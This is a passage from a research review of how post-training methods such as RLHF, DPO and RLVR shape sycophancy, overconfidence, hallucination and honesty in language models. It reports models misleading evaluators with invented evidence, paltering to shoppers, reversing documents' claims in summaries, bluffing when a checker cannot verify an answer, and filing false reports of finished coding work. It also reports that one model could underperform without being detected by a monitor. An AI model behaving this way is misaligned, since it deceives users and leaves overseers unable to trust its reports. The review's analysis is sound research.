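This distinction explains many of the conflicting findings, but not the conflict between the results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the rerun used the same kind of question. That difference more likely comes from how the companies trained their models. Huang and Cai found that training data can have a large effect. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation and measured how much more often a model reversed it after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. For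 OLMo 3 7B, this gap rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, which introduced instruction data. For Apertus 8B, it stayed small until SFT. Across 29 model lineages, post-training as a whole typically changed the gap by about 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves, which may be why base models gave in more readily than in Yao and colleagues' test.

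Comparisons of individual stages also give conflicting results. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), SFT generally causes the largest single increase in sycophancy. On questions of opinion, DPO added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3 but only 2.2 for OLMo 3, where RLVR added 11.7. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, OLMo 3's sycophancy doubled after DPO, but on a different test, which challenged answers the model had already given. DPO may therefore have made OLMo 3 much more likely to back down without making it much more likely to echo opinions. However, Yao and colleagues found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to back down.

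The sycophancy result for OLMo 3 is surprising because the preferred reply in most of OLMo 3's preference pairs is just the one written by a large model rather than a small one, which does not appear to reward agreement. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes attempts to find the sycophantic examples by having a language model label the replies and by searching with a probe. Neither method found the source, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

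One hypothesis is that the model learns how strong writers generally differ from weak ones and takes that difference further than either group does. Tülu 3 also became more sycophantic when the researchers retrained it on pairs of replies, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. Developers therefore have to test the trained model for sycophancy, even after checking that raters didn't favour agreement.

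### Wrong answers that are harder to spot

A reply can win a rater's approval by looking correct, even if it doesn't agree with anyone's opinion. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming.

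The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests, though no one had asked them to do this. The training rewarded answers that passed a short inspection, and a convincing wrong answer can pass as easily as a right one. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, so the size of the effect depends on how carefully people check.

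*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tracks the related property of error verifiability, which is how well a rater can tell whether an answer is right after reading the model's explanation, through the stages of post-training. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater can't do well simply by trusting a model that is usually right. It also gives equal weight to answers that raters judged correctly before seeing the explanation and those they judged incorrectly.

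Post-training raised the accuracy of Tülu 3.1 8B on GSM8K's school maths problems by 56 percentage points. But error verifiability peaked after SFT and fell after DPO, mostly because of wrong answers. The change was clearest for wrong answers that raters had accepted before seeing the explanation. The explanation led raters to recognise the mistake in 71.7% of these cases after SFT, but only 60.2% after DPO. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO made all the explanations more fluent, which removed signs that something was wrong.

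Another possible explanation is that a model stops making easy mistakes as it improves, so those that remain may be harder to spot however it presents them. Splitting the answers by the raters' first judgement only partly controls for this. The researchers also used only 200 questions from each benchmark, so few wrong answers remain once a model gets most questions right. To separate this effect from that of presentation, they could show raters the SFT and DPO models' explanations for the same wrong answers.

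The raters in this comparison were three small language models. In a separate check, the models' judgements agreed moderately with those of 19 students. The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers they saw alone and 80.9% of those that came with an explanation, so on average the explanations didn't help them.

### The marketplace experiment

In the studies by Wen and Zhu, a model might give a wrong answer because it didn't know the right one. *Machine Bullshit* avoided this problem by giving the model the facts. In its simulated online shop, a customer sees three products and their prices, then asks the assistant about a feature, such as whether a television can play 3D films. The assistant's instructions list what it knows about each product. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the instructions listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out.

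They compared two Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and judged whether the assistant had said that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
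| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers inferred the model's belief from its first-token probabilities on a separate multiple-choice question. After RLHF, this belief still mostly matched the facts, but the model's claims to customers matched the belief less closely, and the Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665.

The index rises when a model ignores its beliefs, but also when it needs less evidence to make a positive claim. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it claims a feature whenever its belief is above one half, its index is 0.13. If it lowers that threshold to one sixth, the index rises to 0.35, although its belief still determines every claim. The table is better evidence that the model's claims came to depend less on the facts. Before RLHF, the model was 76 percentage points more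 likely to claim a feature when the product had it than when it didn't. Afterwards, the difference was 30 points.

Customers gave the top rating to more than 80% of the replies after RLHF. But they made worse purchases after replies that used paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became 58 percentage points more common after RLHF, and the harm associated with each case nearly doubled.

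The counts of paltering and other misleading styles are less reliable than the figures in the table, because judging whether a reply is misleading in these ways is much harder than judging whether it claims a feature. Human annotators barely agreed with each other about which replies were misleading. The language model that did the counting matched the majority of annotators 70–90% of the time, and every time when at least 80% of them agreed.

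The shopping test rewarded dishonesty unusually strongly, because the customer rated the reply before finding out what they had bought. On two other tests, one of advice from many kinds of assistant and one of political questions, RLHF made misleading styles more common by only about 4 to 10 percentage points.

### Summaries that contradict their source

Preference optimisation can also lead a model to misreport a document the user has given it. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which models accept as true in one version and reject in the other. The researchers then asked models to summarise each document.

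They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note saying the claim was false. Their measure, the FaithGap, is the share of faithful summaries for documents the model agrees with, minus the share for those it disagrees with. If a model faithfully summarises 98% of the first group and 76% of the second, its FaithGap is 22 percentage points. They call the behaviour behind this gap alignment-induced unfaithfulness.

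Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B to measure the effect of each stage. They used the Tülu 3 data, once in full and once without the safety examples.

| Training data | FaithGap after SFT | Added by DPO | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 9.7 points | 12.1 points | 21.8 points |
| Without safety examples | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 20.2 points |

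DPO therefore added slightly more than half of the final gap in both cases. The first column gives the whole gap after SFT, so SFT caused all of it only if the base model had none.

Removing the safety examples reduced the total gap by only 1.6 points, although the researchers call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. That total combines opposite effects on different topics. After DPO, the model trained without safety examples was 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics but slightly less faithful on factual and mathematical ones. Safety training is therefore only part of the explanation. A model can also replace a document's claim because it is confident that the claim is wrong.

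The kind of error also changed. On safety topics, 6.2% of the released Tülu 3 70B model's summaries reversed the document's claim without any warning after SFT, compared with 46.9% after DPO. The share of hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Reversals are harder to notice than hedges because the reader has to check the original document.

Zahraei and colleagues propose that raters rejected faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that the model learned from this to alter such claims. Their test of the Tülu 3 reward model supports this only in part, because the reward model usually favoured faithful summaries even on safety topics, where the problem was worst. It scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of pairs on those topics, compared with 97.4% on subjective topics.

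Sycophancy alone does not explain these models' behaviour. A summary altered to fit a model's views may even be closer to the truth about the world than the document is. But the user asked what the document says, and the summary misstates it. A model can be truthful about both the document and the world by reporting the document's claim and adding that it is wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

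The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them too much, and OpenAI restored an earlier version a few days later.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. This new reward signal weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI had asked testers to focus on tone and style but hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real traffic.

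Those tests could hardly have revealed the problem, because if training teaches a model to please users in the short term, a test of whether users are pleased will show an improvement. The people giving the thumbs-up had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. OpenAI was explaining a single incident and didn't publish a controlled comparison, so its account shows that this can happen in a major product, but not how much of the effect the new signal caused.

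### Preference data that rewards accuracy

Preference optimisation can also make models more truthful. One example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

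Raters can recognise invented details in a summary because they have the original text, so it makes sense that human feedback helped there. But the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 includes the effect of SFT. OpenAI also tested a model with SFT but no RLHF, and it made up even less than InstructGPT did. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the improvement came with RLHF.

Developers can also build the preference pairs from fact checks instead of general impressions. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write several biographies of the same person, split each one into separate claims, and estimated how many were true. One version checked the claims against Wikipedia, and another relied on the model's own confidence. The researchers marked the biography with the larger share of true claims as the preferred one in each pair, then trained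 the model on the pairs with ordinary DPO. The resulting models made at least 40% fewer factual errors than the standard chat version of Llama 2, both in biographies and in answers to medical questions. A model can also raise its share of true claims by saying less, so evaluators should count the correct claims as well.

Zahraei and colleagues similarly rebuilt their preference pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed documents were preferred, then repeated only the DPO stage. The FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. In both studies the DPO loss function stayed the same, so the content of the pairs must have caused much of the improvement.

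Giving human raters more information helps them find mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of rewriting a model's explanations. Changing the style or adding expressions of confidence didn't help raters find mistakes, but adding the results of an outside fact check did. For mathematics, comparing the explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem also helped.

Another approach is to show the rater a simulated outcome before asking for feedback, a method described on the project page for *Machine Bullshit* as hindsight simulation. In the marketplace example, the customer would find out that the television can't play 3D films before rating the assistant that had promised it could. The researchers report that this greatly reduces the misleading behaviour.

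Even an ideal judge can select only from the replies a model produces. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, then selected the best of 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. With the Claude 2 reward model as the judge, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% still were, because the model never produced a truthful reply to some misconceptions.

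### Approval-seeking or indifference?

The direction of a model's errors helps to distinguish indifference to truth from approval-seeking. An indifferent model should make errors that disappoint the listener as well as errors that please them. In the marketplace, RLHF made false promises much more common but made the opposite error rarer. When a product had the feature, the share of replies that denied it fell from 3.7% to 1.2%. The model had learned to seek approval by giving customers good news. This explains its high Bullshit Index, because claims chosen to please depend less on the model's beliefs.

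The best test for sycophancy is whether a model keeps its confident answers more often than its uncertain ones when a user disagrees. Yao and colleagues found that when a user replied "I think the answer is B", most post-trained models switched to B almost as often when they had been confident in their original answer as when they had been uncertain. OLMo 2 switched on all of its most confident answers. Qwen2.5 changed its uncertain answers more often than its confident ones, as a model would if it treated the remark as weak evidence. The other models deferred to the user. Such deference doesn't require a wish to please, and OLMo 3 apparently learned a similar habit from preference pairs in which no one had rewarded agreement.

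Altered summaries are a different case because the changes depend closely on what the model represents as true about the world. The model therefore isn't indifferent to the truth, and its changes needn't match the user's opinion. If the model also represents what the document says, a reversed summary is closer to a lie in Frankfurt's sense, because it systematically replaces a particular claim with its opposite.

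A model is most likely to become indifferent to the truth when raters reward a quality unrelated to either the facts or what the user hopes to hear, such as firm wording. When asked when a church was built, the model may still choose the date the evidence better supports, but its tone won't reflect how strong that evidence is. If raters also prefer answers that confirm the user's guess, the model will argue just as firmly for the 1840s whenever the user suggests that date.

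A developer can test for both problems with the design of the marketplace experiment. The test set should include questions where the pleasing answer is true, where it is false, and where the model has no evidence either way. If the errors mostly favour the pleasing answer, the preference data or the judge's instructions probably need to change. If the errors fall in both directions and the model sounds equally sure throughout, removing the reward for agreement won't be enough, because the raters also need a way to tell justified confidence from a confident style.

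## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In RLVR, a program with an answer key replaces the rater, so repeating a user's wrong guess earns no reward. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of how sure the model is, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake.

### How GRPO works

A standard RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the program scores each one. GRPO then compares every answer with the rest of its group, using a formula that Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, set out:

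Advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose a model answers the same question about a church ten times, giving the 1820s six times and the 1840s four times. If the answer key gives the 1820s, the average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 1820s answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each 1840s answer has an advantage of −1.22. If the key gives the 1840s, the signs are reversed. When the key gives the 1820s for 60% of such churches, the advantage averages +0.16 for the 1820s and −0.24 for the 1840s over many groups of answers. The model can't distinguish the exceptions, so training makes it more likely to answer the 1820s for every church.

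When all ten answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. The push from training therefore weakens as the model becomes more consistent. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives the size of this push for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the model gives answer A with probability *q*, the push toward A is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference in average reward between the two answers. When *q* is 99%, the push is about one twenty-fourth of its size at 60%, but it is still toward A.

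### Why the reward favours certainty and guessing

In the 60/40 case, a model that gives A with probability *q* earns an average reward of:

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This keeps rising until *q* reaches 1, so RLVR, like preference optimisation, makes the model more accurate even if it learns nothing new about any church. But token probabilities and agreement between samples again both show almost 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. The pretraining loss would penalise this heavily, but a right-or-wrong reward penalises a mistake equally at any level of confidence.

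A penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop this process early. Under the formula from preference optimisation, an average reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the probability of A starts at 60%, it rises to about 92% when β is 0.1 and to practically 100% when β is 0.01.

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR. They claim that, unless the objective also rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much reward. But always answering "the 1820s" does earn more on average than sometimes answering "the 1840s", which supports a weaker conclusion: an optimal model may word its answer in many ways, but its probabilities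 won't reflect any doubt about which answer is correct.

The same scoring encourages guessing, and Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-only benchmarks do too. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. RLVR applies this incentive directly to the model, because the score is the training reward.

Suppose that nine of ten answers to a hard question are "I don't know" and the tenth is a guess with a 10% chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, all ten answers score zero and the reward doesn't change the model. If it is right, the guess gets an advantage of +3 and each refusal gets −0.33. A refusal can never score above its group's average, so this reward can make refusals rarer but never directly makes them more common. Questions that the model always gets wrong don't discourage refusals by themselves, but the model may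 learn to guess on other questions and then guess on these too.

### Confidence after RLVR

Ma and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with its reasoning mode off. They tested it on the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, sampling eight answers to each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers. Their measure of overconfidence, expected calibration error restricted to groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

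The account of this experiment doesn't specify whether the model stated its confidence as a number or the confidence was calculated from token probabilities. The figure is probably not the probability of the whole written solution, since even at 99.9% per token, a 500-token solution has a probability of only 61%. The rise fits the theory, but 30 problems are too few to show how large the effect is in general.

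Results from Xie and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on the same data they used in their SFT and DPO experiments.

| | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of seven tests | 78.2% | 80.6% |
| ECE, average | 0.163 | 0.135 |
| AUROC, average | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 54.2% | 54.4% |
| ECE on TriviaQA | 0.255 | 0.191 |
| AUROC on TriviaQA | 0.829 | 0.869 |

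According to the paper's abstract, GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell on all seven tests. The paper attributes the drop to higher accuracy, which automatically narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence. Higher accuracy can't explain the drop on TriviaQA, where accuracy hardly changed.

A better explanation is that, as in the DPO experiment, the training also rewarded the model for correctly judging its own answers with a yes or no. Its confidence scores on TriviaQA come from these judgements. The effect was also similar, with the jump from low to high confidence moving to about the point where half the answers were right, while the confidence values remained extreme.

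The starting model had already gone through GRPO, so this experiment measures the effect of a second round. When RLVR followed DPO in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 sequences, token confidence became slightly less reliable. Together, the results suggest that RLVR tends to make a model's probabilities more extreme. ECE can still improve if the model becomes more accurate or if training also rewards it for correctly judging its own answers.

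### Refusals and rising attempt rates

The incentive to guess should be easiest to see on questions with no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four small models. They trained the models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, using PPO rather than GRPO, and added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer.

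One of their examples is a math problem about a list of consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1. One number is erased, and the task is to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers deleted the words saying that the list begins with 1, which left many possible answers. The trained model assumed without any basis that there were 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37.

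Refusals fell after training in all four models. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or less after training.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

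| | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 9% | 99% |
| School maths solved (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Competition maths solved (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

Changing what was rewarded restored the refusals, which is strong evidence that the original reward caused their loss. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30%.

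It is less clear whether the models learned to recognise what they don't know. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and the tests with answerable questions covered only mathematics. A model that had started refusing most factual questions, including answerable ones, could also score 99% on the factual test. About 13% of the edited problems failed the researchers' quality check, so training may sometimes have rewarded refusing a solvable problem.

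In their position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that some reported gains come from "attempt inflation", in which models replace abstentions with confident answers. Using ordinary factual questions, they counted how many each model left unanswered, then compared accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence on the questions that every model in the same group had attempted.

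| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ordinary chat version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary chat version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
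| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

After training, the Qwen models attempted far more questions but were no more accurate on those they had also attempted before. SFT on written-out reasoning reduced abstentions about as much as reinforcement learning did, so the effect isn't unique to RLVR. But the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning, so the SFT models may have copied a habit of guessing that R1 learned through RLVR.

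DeepSeek-R1 also attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both models attempted. A higher attempt rate can therefore accompany real improvement. Evaluators have to grade the extra attempts separately to find out whether they are worthwhile, and Tu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on them as modest.

### Do the gains carry over to factual questions?

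Part of RLVR's benefit in mathematics comes from choosing better among answers the model could already produce, as in the 60/40 case. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which the gap between base and RLVR models shrank when both had the same number of attempts, but also longer training runs that produced solutions the base model never reached. A model can sometimes derive a new proof from what it already knows, which isn't possible for a fact such as a person's birthday that it has never read.

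Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with related models that lacked the reasoning training. This selection from their results shows the percentage of factual questions answered correctly:

| Reasoning model and comparison | Reasoning training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, against DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RLVR | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
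| GLM-4-Z1-32B, against its base model | SFT and RLVR | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, against its base model | RLVR only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero, against Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, against Qwen2.5-32B | RLVR only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

Models that had SFT on reasoning examples before RLVR gained a little accuracy, while those that went straight from the base model to RLVR mostly lost accuracy. The second group often repeated the same flawed reasoning or gave a final answer that didn't match it. Some of the loss may therefore reflect a failure to produce a sensible answer outside mathematics, rather than lost knowledge.

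The gains in the first group are harder to attribute to RLVR. DeepSeek-V3 is a finished chat model rather than the checkpoint from just before R1's reinforcement learning, and the GLM comparison combines two stages. Accuracy also rises when a model guesses more, though DeepSeek-R1's better results on shared questions suggest guessing doesn't explain all of its gain.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. It found much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning, including for DeepSeek-R1 compared with V3. The researchers classified 200 errors on one benchmark and traced most to incorrect reasoning steps. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), still lists the effect of a full SFT and RLVR pipeline as disputed.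 The two conclusions could both be right, because a model that attempts more questions can give more right answers and more wrong ones.

The reasoning that RLVR encourages helps models recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, which keeps the stored knowledge the same. They asked simple factual questions, sampled up to 100 answers to each question, and checked whether any was right. With reasoning on, all three models found a right answer to more questions on both datasets, in some cases nearly twice as many.

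Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of SimpleQA questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. The content of the reasoning also helped, because recalling related facts made it easier to reach the right one. But a final answer was more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained an invented fact.

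*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly from facts it hasn't stored. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the first kind and 5–15% of the second. If the model has stored a church's date but can't recall it directly, reasoning may retrieve it. If its sources are split 60/40 on the date, more reasoning adds no evidence. These experiments compare ways of using a finished model, so they suggest that RLVR could help but don't measure the effect of the training itself.

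### Does RLVR make models more honest or less sycophantic?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) provides similar indirect evidence about honesty. It tested models on dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise. The study compared how likely models were to choose the honest option over the deceptive one when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first. Models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases without reasoning, and reasoning made them choose it more often. Longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

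The content of the reasoning doesn't fully explain this. Another model that read the reasoning, with the decision removed, correctly predicted about 97% of honest choices but only 53% of deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Deceptive choices were also less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding noise to the activations reversed them more often. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning disturbs the model's first choice in a similar way, giving the model more chances to settle on the more stable honest choice.

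Most of these models had no special training in reasoning. The test also measures which action a model recommends, rather than whether its own claims match its beliefs. A model could advise the employee to tell the truth and still state an uncertain date as a fact. The result therefore doesn't show that RLVR increases honesty in the sense used here.

Rewarding only correct answers gives the model no separate incentive to please users, but whether it discourages sycophancy depends on the training prompts. If the prompts contain no user opinions, the reward has no direct effect on how the model responds to such opinions. If they contain user guesses that are right 80% of the time, a model whose own evidence favors a different answer by only 60 to 40 will score higher by following the guess. It may then keep deferring to users whose guesses are much less reliable. Prompts in which the user's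 guess is often wrong would teach the model to rely more on its own evidence.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* found that RLVR increased OLMo 3's sycophancy on questions of opinion more than DPO did. This comparison doesn't support a general claim that RLVR reduces sycophancy. Questions of opinion have no answer key, so a model can become more sycophantic on them while its accuracy on checkable questions improves. A controlled test would vary how often users' guesses in the RLVR prompts are right and keep everything else the same.

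### When the checker rewards an unproved claim

All of this assumes that the checking program rewards only correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that RLVR avoids the errors of a learned reward model but can fail when a wrong answer passes the check. Code is the standard example, because faulty code can pass weak tests. Models can also learn to satisfy the checks used in training without learning to satisfy others. Tu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark showing that models trained on a small set of checkable instructions struggled with 58 new kinds of instruction.

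Bottman and Oblomkov studied a task that can't be fully checked. A model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because they may miss a bug. To simulate missed bugs, the researchers always rewarded "correct" without checking it.

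When the function is buggy, the answer "correct" is a bluff that earns a certain payment *b*. An attempt to find the bug earns *r*, but only if the example works, which happens with probability *p*. Finding the bug pays better on average when:

*p* × *r* > *b*

One small coding model gave a working example 73.5% of the time. If a bluff and a confirmed bug both receive 1 point, trying to find the bug earns an average of only 0.735 points, so equal rewards favor bluffing even though the model can usually find the bug. The reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff to make the attempt worthwhile.

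The researchers tested this rule with two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with *p* × *r* above *b* ended in collapse, which they defined as honest answers in at most 20% of cases. Both code models collapsed when *p* × *r* was 0.95 times *b*.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In four runs on a logic task at the same ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell sharply. But the model's success rate then rose from 77% to about 86%, which made honest attempts the better choice again, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. As a control, the researchers replaced the checker with one that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Getting better at the task no longer increased the reward, and all four control runs collapsed.

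Rewarding honest answers much more also caused errors. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, both code models found most of the bugs but ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. An update that made "buggy" more likely for one program also made it more likely for others. When *p* × *r* was twice *b*, the models called correct programs correct about as often as before training.

In the mathematics task, models received a guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know", and those that collapsed declined problems they could have solved. The rewards therefore have to match the model's success rate, which changes during training. The models were small, and the experiments were designed to reward the unchecked claim, so the results explain how training with a checker can produce bluffing but don't show how often this happens in commercial training.

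### False reports of finished work

The same incentive can affect a model's reports about its own work. A coding agent, a model that edits and runs programs, usually ends a task with a summary of what it did. If the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests, a false summary doesn't lower the reward. If a judge reads the summary without running the code, the model can earn a reward for unfinished work by claiming success.

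Rates of such false reports vary greatly between models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for those models (a developer's report on their safety and abilities), gives dishonest code summary rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem, but the models differ in too many ways to identify which change in training was responsible.

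A more capable model may also reason about the check itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "metagaming", meaning a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI separates this from acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation. The distinction matters because a model can reason about being tested and still do the task properly.

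A model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. A developer who wants to catch false reports therefore needs to check them against the files and test results, as well as read the model's reasoning.

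### Error rates of frontier models

Concern about reasoning models grew in 2025, when OpenAI released o3. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time in OpenAI's testing, twice as often as the earlier o1. Because o3 made more claims overall, it made more accurate claims as well as more false ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to explain the result.

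The next generation did much better. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on real ChatGPT use with web access, the four models had these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
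| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. It made far fewer mistakes than o3 and almost as many correct claims, so the improvement didn't come mainly from saying less. o3 had about the same error rates as GPT-4o, while gpt-5-thinking had less than half those of gpt-5-main. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't determine whether its error rate is high or low. Web access also matters, because a model can look up a date that it would otherwise have to guess. On SimpleQA, where the model has to rely on memory, much of the improvement from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini came from declining to answer more often.

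More recent results also cover models' behaviour as agents. The GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover actions such as exceeding the model's authority, and their number can't be converted into a rate of false statements. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also warns that models can recognise some evaluations, so good results there don't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere.

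The independent AA-Omniscience test of factual questions separates wrong answers from abstentions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reports that the model ranked first on the test's overall index and for accuracy, but 15th on the non-hallucination rate. That rate reflects how often a model declines to answer, instead of answering wrongly, on the questions it doesn't get right.

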